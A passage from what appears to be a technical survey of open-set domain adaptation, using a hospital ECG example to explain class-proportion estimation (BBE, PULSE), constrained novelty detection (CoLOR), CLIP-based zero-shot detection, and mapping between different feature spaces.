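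$$\frac{q_T(c)}{q_S(c)} + \frac{1+\gamma}{q_S(c)}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n_T}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n_S}}\right)$$

where γ and δ are settings between 0 and 1. The estimate of 1 − α is the plain ratio at that threshold. With δ = 0.1, γ close to 0 and 1,000 held-out tracings from each domain, the method chooses *c* = 0.5 from the table and estimates α at 9%. With a million from each, it chooses *c* = 0.7 and gets 10%.

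### How background shift inflates the estimate

Suppose the known tracings fall into two groups, A and B. Each makes up half of the archive, but the hospital's known tracings are 80% A and 20% B. With α still at 10%, the hospital's data are 72% A, 18% B and 10% novel. The ratio of target share to source share is 0.72/0.5 = 1.44 for A and 0.18/0.5 = 0.36 for B. Subtracting the smaller ratio from 1 gives an estimated novel share of 64%. Even without any novel tracings, the ratio for B would be 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the estimate would be 60%.

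BBE always errs in this direction if support overlap and separability hold, the classifier is ideal and the data are unlimited. The ratio of the known-class target distribution to the source distribution averages 1 over the source. A shift that raises the ratio for some inputs must therefore lower it for others, and BBE uses the lowest ratio. If one kind of known tracing has disappeared from the hospital, the lowest ratio is zero and BBE estimates α at 100%.

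Of the hospital tracings, 10% still lie outside the archive's support, so the data contain the correct share, but the smallest ratio no longer measures it.

### PULSE: correcting for changed class proportions

If A and B are two known diagnoses, and each looks the same in both domains, the learner can correct for the shift before it estimates α. Garg and colleagues designed PULSE (positive and unlabelled learning post label shift estimation) for this case. It has six steps:

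1. Split the source and target data into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Train an ordinary classifier $f_s$ on the labelled source data.
3. Use it to estimate the relative proportions of the known classes in the target. Dividing these by the source proportions gives a weight $w_j$ for each class.
4. Resample the source data to match the estimated proportions.
5. Apply PU learning to the resampled source and the target. This gives an estimate of α and a classifier $f_d$, whose output is the probability that a target input is known.
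6. Combine the two classifiers. The probability of "unknown" is $1 - f_d(x)$, and the probability of known class *j* is

$$f_d(x)\,\frac{w_j\,f_{s,j}(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,f_{s,i}(x)}$$

In the example, step 4 turns the archive into 80% A and 20% B. The ratios 0.72/0.8 and 0.18/0.2 are then both 0.9, and step 5 gives the correct α of 10%. The weights are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If the source classifier finds A and B equally likely for a tracing and $f_d$ is 0.9, the final probabilities are 72% for A, 18% for B and 10% for "unknown".

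PULSE estimates α only once. A simpler method solves a separate PU problem for each known class, as in the earlier example with two diagnoses, and assigns the remaining share to the novel class. Garg and colleagues found that the errors accumulate and that this method grossly underestimates the novel share. For example, if ten known classes each make up 9% of the target and each estimate is one percentage point too high, the estimates add up to 100%, and the novel class gets a share of 0% instead of 10%.

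PULSE was tested on seven datasets: three of photographs, two of medical images, one of newsgroup posts and one of cell data. It improved target accuracy by 10–25% over general-purpose open-set adaptation methods. In all seven tests, only the class proportions changed between source and target, as PULSE assumes.

PULSE can't make the correction if A and B are groups within one diagnosis, such as inpatients and outpatients. The archive has no labels for these groups, so step 4 can't rebalance them, and the estimate of α stays at 64%. This is general background shift, for which strong positivity gives no guarantee.

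### Why a domain discriminator misses a rare class

A domain discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell source inputs from target inputs. Its output can serve as a novelty score, since only target inputs can be novel. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the score approaches $\log(P_T(x)/P_S(x))$. This limit is infinite for novel inputs under separability, because the source never produces them, and finite for known inputs under support overlap. The discriminator then detects the novel class perfectly, regardless of the background shift.

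With limited data, the result depends on what reduces the discriminator's errors most. Suppose there are 1,000 archive tracings, split equally between A and B, and 1,000 hospital tracings. This time, 784 of the hospital's tracings are from A, 196 are from B, and only 20 are novel.

| The rule flags | Archive tracings flagged | Hospital tracings flagged | Errors in telling the domains apart |
|---|---|---|---|
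| Group A | 500 | 784 | 716 |
| Novel tracings | 0 | 20 | 980 |
| Group A and novel tracings | 500 | 804 | 696 |

Flagging only the novel class detects it perfectly but makes the most errors, because it assigns 980 hospital tracings to the archive. Flagging only group A makes 264 fewer errors, even though it detects no novel tracings. Once a discriminator has learned to flag group A, also flagging the novel class adds only 20 correct answers, so a model with limited capacity or data may not learn to do so. If it does flag both, only 20 of the 804 flagged tracings are novel.

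The result reverses when novel tracings are common. If 500 of the hospital's tracings were novel and the rest were still 80% A, flagging only the novel ones would make 500 errors and flagging group A would make 1,100.

### CoLOR: few false alarms on the source

The false alarms on the archive reveal the difference between the two rules in the table. Group A also occurs in the archive, so flagging it causes 500 false alarms there, while flagging the novel tracings causes none. CoLOR (constrained learning for open-set recognition), the method of Chaudhari and colleagues, uses this difference. Let $F_S(h)$ and $F_T(h)$ be the fractions of the source and target data that a detector *h* flags. For a candidate share *a*, CoLOR's basic rule is

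$$\min_{h \in H}\; F_S(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F_T(h) \geq a$$

(The paper also prints a version with the inequality reversed, which a model could satisfy by flagging nothing.)

With *a* = 2%, the best detector in the example flags the 20 novel tracings and has no false alarms. With *a* = 5%, it has to flag 30 known tracings as well. The cheapest ones to flag come from group A, where 784 hospital tracings correspond to 500 in the archive, so 30 of them cost about 19 false alarms, or 1.9% of the archive. False alarms therefore start to rise once the novel tracings run out, and CoLOR uses this to choose among the candidates:

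1. Split the source and target data into training and validation parts.
2. Train one network that turns each input into a representation. On top of it, train an ordinary classifier for the known classes and a separate output, or head, for each candidate share. The experiments used ten candidates between 0.02 and 0.45.
3. On the validation data, measure what fraction of the source and of the target each head flags.
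4. Discard the heads that flag 1% or more of the source, and keep the one that flags the largest fraction of the target.

During training, a smooth function replaces the count of flagged inputs, and each head has a multiplier that controls how strongly the constraint affects the loss. Wald and Saria had already used this kind of constrained rule, with small models and a separate training run for each candidate. In CoLOR, all heads share one representation, which makes searching over candidates practical for a large network.

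The 1% limit allows for noise, but it also permits mistakes. In the example, a head that raises 10 false alarms on the archive can flag about 15 known hospital tracings in addition to the 20 novel ones. If a rare group makes up 0.9% of the archive and 20% of the hospital's tracings, a head can flag the whole group and stay within the limit. Wald and Saria's condition on rare events, discussed earlier, rules out such shifts.

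### The theorem and its limits

Chaudhari and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified problem that has one known class. The detector is a linear score, *w*·*x*, and the inputs have more dimensions, *d*, than there are training examples. Known inputs are normally distributed around a point μ in the source and around −μ in the target. Novel inputs are normally distributed around −η. The standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$ in each direction, except that known inputs don't vary along η and novel inputs don't vary along μ. The length of μ, $r_\mu$, measures the background shift, and the length of η, $r_\eta$, measures how strongly the novel class stands out.

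Both methods choose the shortest vector *w* that meets their constraints. Both require *w*·*x* ≥ 1 for every target example. For every source example, the discriminator requires *w*·*x* ≤ −1, while the constrained rule requires only *w*·*x* ≤ 0.

Write $N_S$ and $N_T$ for the numbers of source and target examples, *N* for their sum, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{novel}}$ for the two parts of the target. The theorem's conditions are:

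- *d* > 300, $N_T > 10$, $N_S \geq N_T$ and $1/N_T \leq \alpha < N/(1024\,N_T)$
- $r_\mu$ and $r_\eta$ are both at least $16/\sqrt{N_T}$
- $r_\mu \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{N_{\text{known}}}$
- $r_\eta / r_\mu \leq 1/\bigl(8(1+\sqrt{N_T N_{\text{novel}}})\bigr)$
- $c_1\log(c_2/\delta) \leq \min(\sqrt{N}, \sqrt{d/N})$, for two constants $c_1$ and $c_2$

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the discriminator's AUROC is then below 0.5 and the constrained rule's is above 0.9.

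These conditions hold only for extremely rare novel classes. The third and fourth conditions together imply that $r_\eta$ is at most $1/(16\sqrt{N_{\text{novel}}})$. Since $r_\eta$ must also be at least $16/\sqrt{N_T}$, α can be at most 1/65,536. The hospital would need at least 65,536 tracings for each novel one.

The claim about the constrained rule also appears to be wrong. Suppose that the target data contain a single novel example. A vector *w* of length about 1 can give this example a score of 1 by matching its noise. To give new novel inputs a score of 1, *w* has to point along −η and have a length of at least $1/r_\eta$, which is at least 16 under the conditions. Both methods select the shortest vector, so both memorize the single example. New known target inputs then score about 1 because of the shift, new novel inputs score close to 0, and the AUROC is below 0.5 for both methods.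 The error in the published proof seems to be in an average over the target examples, which gives the few novel inputs as much weight as all the known ones.

The simplified rule also differs from CoLOR in having to flag every target training example, whereas CoLOR's advantage in the table above came from having to flag only a few.

A simulation gives the constrained rule better support. It used 3,000 dimensions and a novel share of 15%, and $r_\eta$ was ten times $r_\mu$, which is far outside the theorem's conditions. With μ and η at right angles, the AUROC was 0.94 for CoLOR and 0.51 for the discriminator. CoLOR's AUROC fell to 0.88 at 45° and 0.69 at 22.5°. At 11.25° it was 0.29, so CoLOR usually ranked known inputs as more novel than novel ones. Novel inputs resemble the shifted known inputs more closely at smaller angles, and the constraint does not help when the two look alike.

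### Results on indoor and outdoor scenes

The main experiment used the indoor and outdoor scenes from SUN397 described earlier. For each known class of indoor scene, Chaudhari and colleagues picked eight subtypes, such as bakery shops and banquet halls, and changed their proportions between source and target to create the background shift. The novel class was one of three groups of natural outdoor scenes: water, ice and snow; mountains, hills, desert and sky; or forest, field and jungle. Novel images made up about 7% of the target on average. They ran the experiment five times for each group, with different random shifts.

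The table gives averages over the 15 runs, with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. OSCR here means the area under the OSCR curve. Random scores would have an AUPRC of about 0.07. uPU, a method from PU learning, estimates the loss on novel inputs by subtracting the source's contribution from the target's, as the open-set difference does.

| Method | AUPRC, no shift | AUPRC, shift | AUROC, shift | OSCR, shift |
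|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| uPU | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| OSBP | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| PULSE | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| ARPL | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| CAC | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| ANNA | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| CoLOR | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Without the shift, the discriminator is as good as CoLOR, because the novel class is the only systematic difference between the domains. The shift nearly halves the discriminator's AUPRC but lowers CoLOR's by only 0.08, as expected from the argument about rare classes. The discriminator's AUROC of 0.91 doesn't reflect most of this loss, because with 93 known images for every 7 novel ones, precision drops greatly when even a small fraction of the known images rank highly.

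Something other than shift causes PULSE's low score, since its AUPRC is only 0.20 even without shift. This is surprising because PULSE, like the plain discriminator, trains a classifier on source and target data, and the discriminator separates the same images almost perfectly.

The shared representation accounts for part of CoLOR's advantage. Training the novelty heads without a classifier for the known classes lowered AUPRC from 0.91 to 0.80. Joint training also helped with the known classes. CoLOR correctly classified 83% of the target scenes from those classes, compared with 72% for a classifier trained only on the source.

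CoLOR was much better at ranking images than at estimating α. In the five runs with water, ice and snow as the novel class, about 6% of the target was novel, but the selected heads flagged between 8% and 18% of the target validation images. For the head that flagged 18%, at least two thirds of the flagged images must have been known. That head flagged at least an eighth of the known target images but less than 1% of the source images, so the shift had made some kinds of image that were rare in the source common in the target. A hospital that used the flagged fraction as its estimate of the novel share could overestimate it threefold.

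The shares that the heads flagged also didn't match their candidate shares. In one run, the head trained to flag at least 2% of the target flagged 18%, while the head for 45% flagged 4%. In another run, seven of the ten heads had an AUROC of 0.54 or less, but the selection rule picked one with 0.95. So the candidates serve less as estimates of α than as a way to train ten different detectors, and the false-alarm limit helps select a good one. The range of candidates still matters. Raising the lowest candidate from 0.02 to 0.2 reduced AUPRC for water, ice and snow from 0.93 to 0.59.

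### How much the choice of scenes helps

SUN397 fits CoLOR's assumptions unusually well. The shift changes only how often each kind of room appears, so support overlap holds almost by construction. Separability is also likely, because a forest or a snowfield looks very different from a shop or an office. Open sky, vegetation and the absence of walls are strong cues that don't depend on the mix of rooms. The discriminator's AUPRC of 1.00 without the shift confirms that the network's features can separate the two groups.

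The experiment therefore shows that background shift can make a discriminator fail even when the novel class is easy to recognize, and that CoLOR can largely prevent this. It provides little evidence about novel classes that resemble the known ones. A harder test would use an unfamiliar type of room as the novel class. In the hospital example, a new abnormality that changes one part of the heartbeat is probably more like an unfamiliar room than a forest.

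### Results on small photographs and product reviews

The other two datasets are less favourable. In the CIFAR100 experiment, the known classes were aquatic mammals, flowers, fishes and birds, and the shift changed the proportions of the species within each. The novel class was babies, men, butterflies, rockets or streetcars. All the methods that adapt to the target used a small network, ResNet-18, trained from scratch. In the Amazon experiment, the classes were product categories, and each of six served in turn as the novel class. The shift changed the proportions of positive and negative reviews, and the methods used features from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model.

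The paper's two summary tables give different values for the novel class's share in these experiments. Its detailed results support averages of about 7% for CIFAR100 and 16% for Amazon.

| Method | CIFAR100: AUROC | AUPRC | OSCR | Amazon: AUROC | AUPRC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| uPU | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
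| PULSE | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| ARPL | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| CoLOR | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

CoLOR has the highest AUPRC on both datasets, but it leads uPU by only 0.03 on Amazon. On CIFAR100, its OSCR is lower than PULSE's and ARPL's. On data like this, a hospital that needs both a diagnosis and a warning might therefore do better with PULSE, even though CoLOR ranks novel images better.

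Background shift explains little of CoLOR's weaker performance on CIFAR100, because its AUROC was 0.77 with the shift and only 0.80 without it. The larger problem seems to be that a small network trained from scratch doesn't separate the novel classes well. CoLOR's AUPRC was 0.43 for rockets and 0.44 for streetcars, but only 0.21 for butterflies and 0.20 for men. For men, ARPL had a higher AUROC than CoLOR (0.80 compared with 0.70), although ARPL never uses the target data. On Amazon, whose categories failed the separability check described earlier, CoLOR's AUROC ranged from 0.87 for digital music to 0.68 for industrial and scientific products, where CAC reached 0.74.

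Better features can also reduce the need for the constraint. The discriminator's performance on SUN397 came closer to CoLOR's when both used CLIP, a large pretrained model.

### How rare is too rare?

On SUN397, Chaudhari and colleagues varied the novel share and found that CoLOR's advantage was clearest below 20%. Above 30%, the other methods quickly caught up in AUPRC, as expected from the errors in the discriminator example. Below 1%, all the comparison methods failed.

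When the novel class's share is very low, CoLOR's false-alarm limit becomes a problem. Suppose that 10 of the hospital's 10,000 tracings are novel, the known classes haven't shifted, and a head flags all 10 novel tracings along with 1% of the known ones. The cardiologists then review about 110 tracings, of which 9% are novel. A limit of 0.1% would reduce the list to about 20. But the learner has to check that limit on held-out archive tracings. On 1,000 of them, a head with a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.1% causes one false alarm on average, so the check can't reliably distinguish it from a head with twice that rate.

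## Using large pretrained models

The scores in the last section depended heavily on the network that produced the representations. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI released in 2021, is a common replacement for networks pretrained on ImageNet. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs. Researchers can keep only its image encoder, which turns an image into a representation, and train an adaptation method on top. Or they can use its text encoder as well, to compare each image with written descriptions of the known classes and of possible novel ones.

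### The same methods with better features

Chaudhari and colleagues repeated their SUN397 experiment with CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. They left the encoder unchanged and trained two layers on top of it. The table gives results under background shift:

| Method | Known-class accuracy, ResNet-50 | Known-class accuracy, CLIP | AUPRC, ResNet-50 | AUPRC, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only classifier | 0.72 | 0.97 | – | – |
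| CAC | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| PULSE | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Domain discriminator | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| OSBP | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| CoLOR | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

With CLIP features, a classifier that has never used the target data correctly classifies 97% of the shifted scenes from known classes, which leaves adaptation almost nothing to correct. CAC, which also ignores the target data, improves the most at detecting the novel class. But accuracy on the known classes doesn't determine how well a method detects a rare novel class. PULSE and CoLOR are within a point of each other in accuracy but differ by 0.35 in AUPRC. OSBP detects the novel class slightly worse with CLIP features than without them.

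The two encoders differ in size and architecture as well as in training data, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from learning with text. *Universal Domain Adaptation from Foundation Models* (Deng and Jia, 2023) also tests DINOv2, a large encoder trained on images alone. On four benchmarks in the universal setting, where the source also has classes of its own, a source-only classifier had an average HOS of 47.6% with ResNet-50, 74.6% with DINOv2 and 77.0% with CLIP. UniOT, an adaptation method based on optimal transport, had 66.4%, 75.8% and 83.1% with the same encoders. Its lead over the source-only classifier shrank from 19 points with ResNet-50 to 1 with DINOv2 and 6 with CLIP.

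These results all use a frozen encoder. Deng and Jia also trained the encoder in a test on VisDA with a smaller version of CLIP. UniOT's HOS fell from 75.9% to 15.0%, and the source-only classifier's fell from 70.3% to 2.2%. Deng and Jia used the same learning rate for every pretrained encoder, so a lower learning rate might have prevented these drops.

### Zero-shot detection, step by step

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space, and training made the vectors of matching images and texts similar. A zero-shot classifier uses this similarity directly, without labelled examples for the task:

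1. Write a description of each known class, such as "a photo of a mug", and encode it as a vector $v_c$.
2. Encode the image as a vector *z*.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between *z* and each $v_c$.
4. Turn the similarities into probabilities with a softmax, where the temperature τ controls how much a small difference counts:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\cos(z, v_c)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{\cos(z, v_j)/\tau}}$$

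5. Return "unknown" if the highest probability is below a threshold. Otherwise, return the class with the highest probability.

Suppose the known classes are computer, mug and lamp, τ is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.8:

| Image | Similarity to "computer" | Similarity to "mug" | Similarity to "lamp" | Highest probability | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing of a mug | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.997 | mug |
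| Photograph of a bicycle | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.58 | unknown |
| Photograph of a keyboard | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.997 | computer |

The bicycle resembles none of the descriptions, so the detector rejects it. The keyboard is also novel, but it is much closer to "computer" than to the other two descriptions, so softmax gives "computer" a probability close to 1.

Adding descriptions of candidate novel classes can correct the error. If the list also contains "keyboard", with a similarity of 0.31, "keyboard" gets a probability of 98% and the detector returns "unknown". But adding a candidate can also make the detector reject a known object. If the list contains "cup" and the drawing of the mug has a similarity of 0.30 to it, "cup" gets 73% and the detector returns "unknown".

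ZOC, a zero-shot detector from 2022, uses a text decoder to propose candidate names for what each image shows. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested random strings such as "braxl" and random vectors as negative labels. They also found that adding more and more real class names worsened both classification and the detection of unknown objects.

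### How well zero-shot detection works

On SUN397, Chaudhari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.82 for ZOC both with and without background shift. ZOC doesn't learn from the source data, and the shift changes only how often each kind of room appears, so each image's score stays the same. A shift that changed the images themselves could change their scores. ZOC's AUPRC was only 0.23, compared with 0.91 for CoLOR on the weaker ResNet-50 features, and its OSCR was 0.48. ZOC used a smaller CLIP encoder than the one in the table above, which may partly explain why it did worse than the methods there.

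The ranking reverses on the small photographs of CIFAR100, where ZOC had an AUROC of 0.95 and CoLOR had 0.77. The adaptive methods there trained a small network from scratch, so the gap mostly reflects the value of pretraining. ZOC was weakest on butterflies, with an AUPRC of 0.32 compared with 0.96 for streetcars.

Miller and colleagues tested six vision-language models on ImageNet. They classified each image twice, once with all 1,000 class names available and once with the name of its own class removed, so that any known class the model returned the second time was an error. A detector then had to separate these errors from the correct answers in the first round. CLIP's maximum probability had an AUROC of 79.7%. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% of the accepted predictions were correct, compared with 38% for a random score. The test is hard because ImageNet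 has many similar classes, so when the name of one dog breed is removed, the names of other breeds remain.

The raw cosine similarity did worse than the softmax probability, with an AUROC of 72.2% for CLIP. In the example above, it would have ranked the keyboard as slightly more novel than the mug, but such cases apparently matter less than the differences in how strongly images match text in general.

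The choice of temperature matters as much as the choice of score. With τ = 1 in the example, the drawing of the mug has a highest probability of 35% and the bicycle 34%, so a threshold of 0.8 rejects everything. Deng and Jia observed the same failure on real data. Their method, CLIP distillation, trains a classifier to reproduce CLIP's zero-shot probabilities on the target images. To choose τ, it splits the source classes in half, treats one half as novel, and looks for the temperature that makes the model's confidence match its accuracy on known classes and stay low on novel ones. The table averages their results over the open-set versions of Office, Office-Home, VisDA and DomainNet, all with CLIP's encoder:

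| Method | HOS (%) | Area under the OSCR curve (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only classifier | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| UniOT | 84.9 | 82.2 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | – | 85.9 |
| CLIP distillation, τ = 1 | 0.4 | 87.0 |
| CLIP distillation, chosen τ | 83.5 | 87.7 |

Setting τ to 1 reduces HOS to almost zero but hardly changes the area under the curve. Zero-shot CLIP has a larger area under the curve than UniOT. An adaptation method that beats a zero-shot baseline on HOS may therefore do so because of a better threshold.

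### Adapting a vision-language model to the target

The keyboard in the example comes from a real case. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Retraining*, found that CLIP places nearly all of Office-Home's keyboards among its computers, and that about half of the benchmark's novel classes gather around one known class in this way. They argue that training a model to push such images away distorts relationships that CLIP has learned correctly. Their method, VLM-OpenXpert, trains nothing and works on the whole unlabelled target set:

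1. Compute the entropy of each image's zero-shot probabilities.
2. Transform the entropies so that they are closer to normally distributed, fit two normal distributions, and set the threshold halfway between their means.
3. Take the images whose entropy is well above the threshold, and find the main directions in which their representations lie. Do the same for the images well below it.
4. Subtract part of each representation's component along the "unknown" directions. The part removed is between 27% and 73%, and is larger for images that fit these directions better.
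5. Compute the entropies and the threshold again, and reject the images above it. The others keep the class that CLIP first gave them.

The table shows the effects of the threshold and the subtraction separately. It gives average HOS in per cent for CLIP and two similar models, SigLIP and ALIGN. The fixed threshold is half the maximum score.

| Model | Fixed threshold | Fitted threshold | Fitted threshold and subtraction |
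|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.9 | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| SigLIP | 52.1 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| ALIGN | 70.9 | 77.0 | 78.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the threshold, as it does with UEO, an existing method that fine-tunes CLIP on the target images. Replacing UEO's threshold raised its HOS on Office-Home from 67.0% to 75.9%, and the subtraction added another 2.9 points.

VLM-OpenXpert performs about as well as methods that require training. With CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder on Office-Home, its HOS was 81.2%, compared with 80.3% for UniOT and 79.8% for COCA, a source-free method. With ViT-B/32, its HOS was 80.0%, slightly below the 80.4% of UOTA, which trains on the target images. On DomainNet, it beat MCM (maximum concept matching), a zero-shot detector that uses the highest softmax probability, by 5.1 points with CLIP but by only 0.3 with ALIGN.

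The threshold rule assumes that known and novel images are about equally common, which is roughly true of these benchmarks. It rejects about the same fraction of known images regardless of α. If only 1% of the images were novel, most of the rejected images would probably belong to known classes. Step 3 can also miss the classes that most need it, because a keyboard image with low entropy doesn't enter the "unknown" group. Li, Li and colleagues say this initial selection is why some novel classes remain attached to a known one.

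Other methods split the target data before training on it. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation with Visual-Language Foundation Models* (Yu, Irie and Aizawa, 2023) splits the data by the entropy of CLIP's zero-shot predictions. It then trains a separate adaptation model to match CLIP's predictions on the low-entropy images and make uncertain predictions on the rest.

Chen (2025), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation*, splits the data by a gradient instead. The method builds on CoOp, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with four vectors that it learns from labelled images. After such training, the maximum softmax probability is often above 0.99 for source images but lower for target images of the same classes, so a threshold set on the source rejects too many of them. Chen looks for a score that shifts less. It measures how strongly the learned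 vectors *w* would have to change to make the prediction uniform. Up to a constant factor, the gradient is

$$g = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \left(p_c - \tfrac{1}{k}\right) J_c^\top z$$

where $J_c$ describes how the text vector of class *c* changes with *w*. An image counts as novel if the length of *g* is above a threshold that 90% of source images stay below. Training then uses the model's own predictions as pseudo-labels for the accepted images, and pushes the predictions for the others towards uniform.

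An earlier detector, GradNorm, treats a large gradient as a sign of a known class. It uses the gradient of a final classification layer. This gradient has no $J_c$, and its length depends mainly on the differences $p_c - 1/k$. With ten classes, the vector of these differences has length 0.94 when one class has probability 0.99, and 0.41 when three classes have probability 0.3 each. Chen found the opposite order for the learned vectors and attributes it to $J_c$. Chen observed this with one model on one benchmark, and the derivation doesn't prove that the order will reverse elsewhere.

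Chen's results are averages over the 12 Office-Home tasks. All three methods use the maximum softmax probability at test time, so the gradient affects only training.

| Method | AUROC (%) | CCR at an FPR of 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 87.0 | 66.8 |
| CoOp | 85.6 | 64.6 |
| Gradient-aware separation | 87.6 | 69.5 |

The gain over zero-shot CLIP is 0.6 points of AUROC and 2.7 points of CCR. Learning the prompt from source images alone did worse than not learning it. Chen credits the gain to the pseudo-labels, based on an ablation study. The loss on suspected novel images is listed with an AUROC of 86.1%, below that of zero-shot CLIP. The study doesn't compare the gradient with another way of splitting the data, such as entropy, so the gradient's own contribution is unknown.

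Training with only the known class names can bias a model against the novel classes. In *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, Qin, Tang and colleagues (2026) study models that adapt to unlabelled images with part of the class list and later receive the full list. Pseudo-labelling assigns images of the omitted classes to the listed ones, and the model keeps doing this even after it receives the missing names. To reduce this bias, they cluster the target images into twice as many groups as there are listed classes, and train on these groups along with the names. On the texture dataset DTD, their method assigned 5 percentage points more of the omitted-class images to some omitted class than the best existing adaptation method did. They aim to recognize omitted classes once the names are available, but the same bias would make a detector accept novel images as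 known.

Novel classes that closely resemble a known class remain difficult to detect. *The Finer the Better* (2025) argues that models have trouble rejecting them with either handwritten or learned prompts, because these prompts capture the image as a whole and miss local details. Its method, SeeCLIP, adds such details to the comparison between images and prompts.

### Is a class novel if the encoder has already encountered it?

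Miller and colleagues argue that an object is novel to CLIP whenever its name is missing from the list the model is given, because CLIP can only assign names from that list. A keyboard is then novel if "keyboard" is not listed, even though CLIP's training data probably contain many captioned pictures of keyboards. Their results support part of this argument. CLIP was probably trained on images of nearly every class in ImageNet, and it still fails to detect when the right name is missing.

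Chaudhari and colleagues object that CLIP's training data are not public, so nobody can construct a test with classes that are certain to be new to it. A high detection score may then reflect what the encoder learned about the "novel" class in pretraining, and so overstate how well it detects classes that were absent from its training data.

The two positions concern different uses. If a hospital's archive lacks a disease that cardiologists have long recognized, the disease should count as novel because it is missing from the list of known classes, and an encoder's previous knowledge of it is an advantage. For a disease like COVID-19 in early 2020, a test on familiar diseases could overestimate how well a method detects it, though neither paper measures by how much. Researchers could measure this by training two encoders on the same public data, leaving one class out of the second encoder's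 data, and comparing how well each detects that class. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest LAION, a public collection of images and captions, as a basis for such benchmarks.

Other pretrained models have this problem too. Chaudhari and colleagues chose SUN397 partly because they consider its categories completely different from those in ImageNet, on which their ResNet-50 was trained. But ImageNet's classes include alp, valley, seashore and volcano, which overlap with the mountains and water that served as novel classes. Pretraining may therefore have improved CoLOR's results with ResNet-50 as well.

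### Data without a suitable encoder

Zero-shot detection requires an encoder that maps the input into the same space as text. This requirement is difficult to meet for factory sensor logs or tables of laboratory values, because the channels or columns differ from site to site and the same number can mean different things at each. ImageBind was also built to embed motion-sensor readings, but Miller and colleagues tested it only on images. A hospital could give CLIP photographs of its paper ECGs, but an encoder trained on captioned web images may well fail to capture a small change in one wave.

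A pretrained encoder without matching text can still provide features for an adaptation method, as RoBERTa did for the Amazon reviews. Without any pretrained encoder, the learner has to train its own representation or use the recorded variables directly. Those variables can be enough to detect a novel class, as they were for the novel cell type in Wald and Saria's gene-expression data. But if they lack the necessary information, as in the intensive-care records, no encoder can restore it.

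## Mapping two different feature spaces into one

So far, the hospital has converted its paper tracings to the archive's signal format. Without that conversion, the two domains contain different kinds of data. A ten-second digital ECG with 12 leads, sampled 500 times a second, is a list of 60,000 voltages. A scan of a paper ECG is a grid of perhaps a million pixels, most of them showing blank paper.

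Distance isn't defined between a list of voltages and a grid of pixels, so the learner can't look for the archive recordings closest to a scanned tracing. A network built for the recordings also can't take the scan as input. Most of the methods described so far therefore can't take their usual first step, which is to run a source classifier on the target data.

Support overlap is also meaningless between scans and lists of voltages, because no input can be both. It becomes meaningful only after a mapping puts both kinds of input into a common representation, and whether it then holds depends on the mapping. This follows from the definitions, not from experiments.

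### One mapping per domain

The usual remedy is to learn two mappings into the same representation space, $f_s$ for source inputs and $f_t$ for target inputs. A single classifier $h$ then takes the outputs of both as input. Most of the labels used to train $h$ come from the archive, so a paper tracing gets the right diagnosis only if $f_t$ maps it close to archive recordings with that diagnosis.

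Suppose that $f_s$ sends all source examples of class A to −1 and all those of class B to +1, in equal numbers. The target inputs form three clusters of equal size, at 10 (class A), 20 (class B) and 30 (the novel class). The classifier returns A at −1, B at +1 and "unknown" everywhere else. Here are three possible choices of $f_t$:

| Target mapping | Class A, at 10 | Class B, at 20 | Novel class, at 30 |
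|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: (*x* − 15)/5 | −1, "A" | +1, "B" | 3, "unknown" |
| Swapped: −(*x* − 15)/5 | +1, "B" | −1, "A" | −3, "unknown" |
| Shifted: (*x* − 25)/5 | −3, "unknown" | −1, "A" | +1, "B" |

Each mapping puts two target clusters exactly on the two source classes and leaves one third of the target data outside. The unlabelled data fit all three mappings equally well, and knowing that α is one third doesn't help choose between them. The swapped mapping detects every novel input but mislabels every input from a known class, while the shifted mapping gets every input wrong. Six linear mappings fit this well, because any of the three clusters can be left out and the other two can be matched to the source classes in either order.

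One labelled target example per known class is enough to choose between the candidate mappings. If a cardiologist labels one tracing at 10 as A and one at 20 as B, only the correct mapping agrees with both labels. The label at 10 alone would rule out all but the correct mapping and (*x* − 20)/10, which puts the novel cluster on class B.

Two labels are enough here because a linear mapping is fixed once we know where it sends two points. A neural network could fit both labels and still send the cluster at 30 to +1, on top of class B. Labels for the known classes therefore help place those classes but don't directly show where the novel class should go.

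### What the target error depends on
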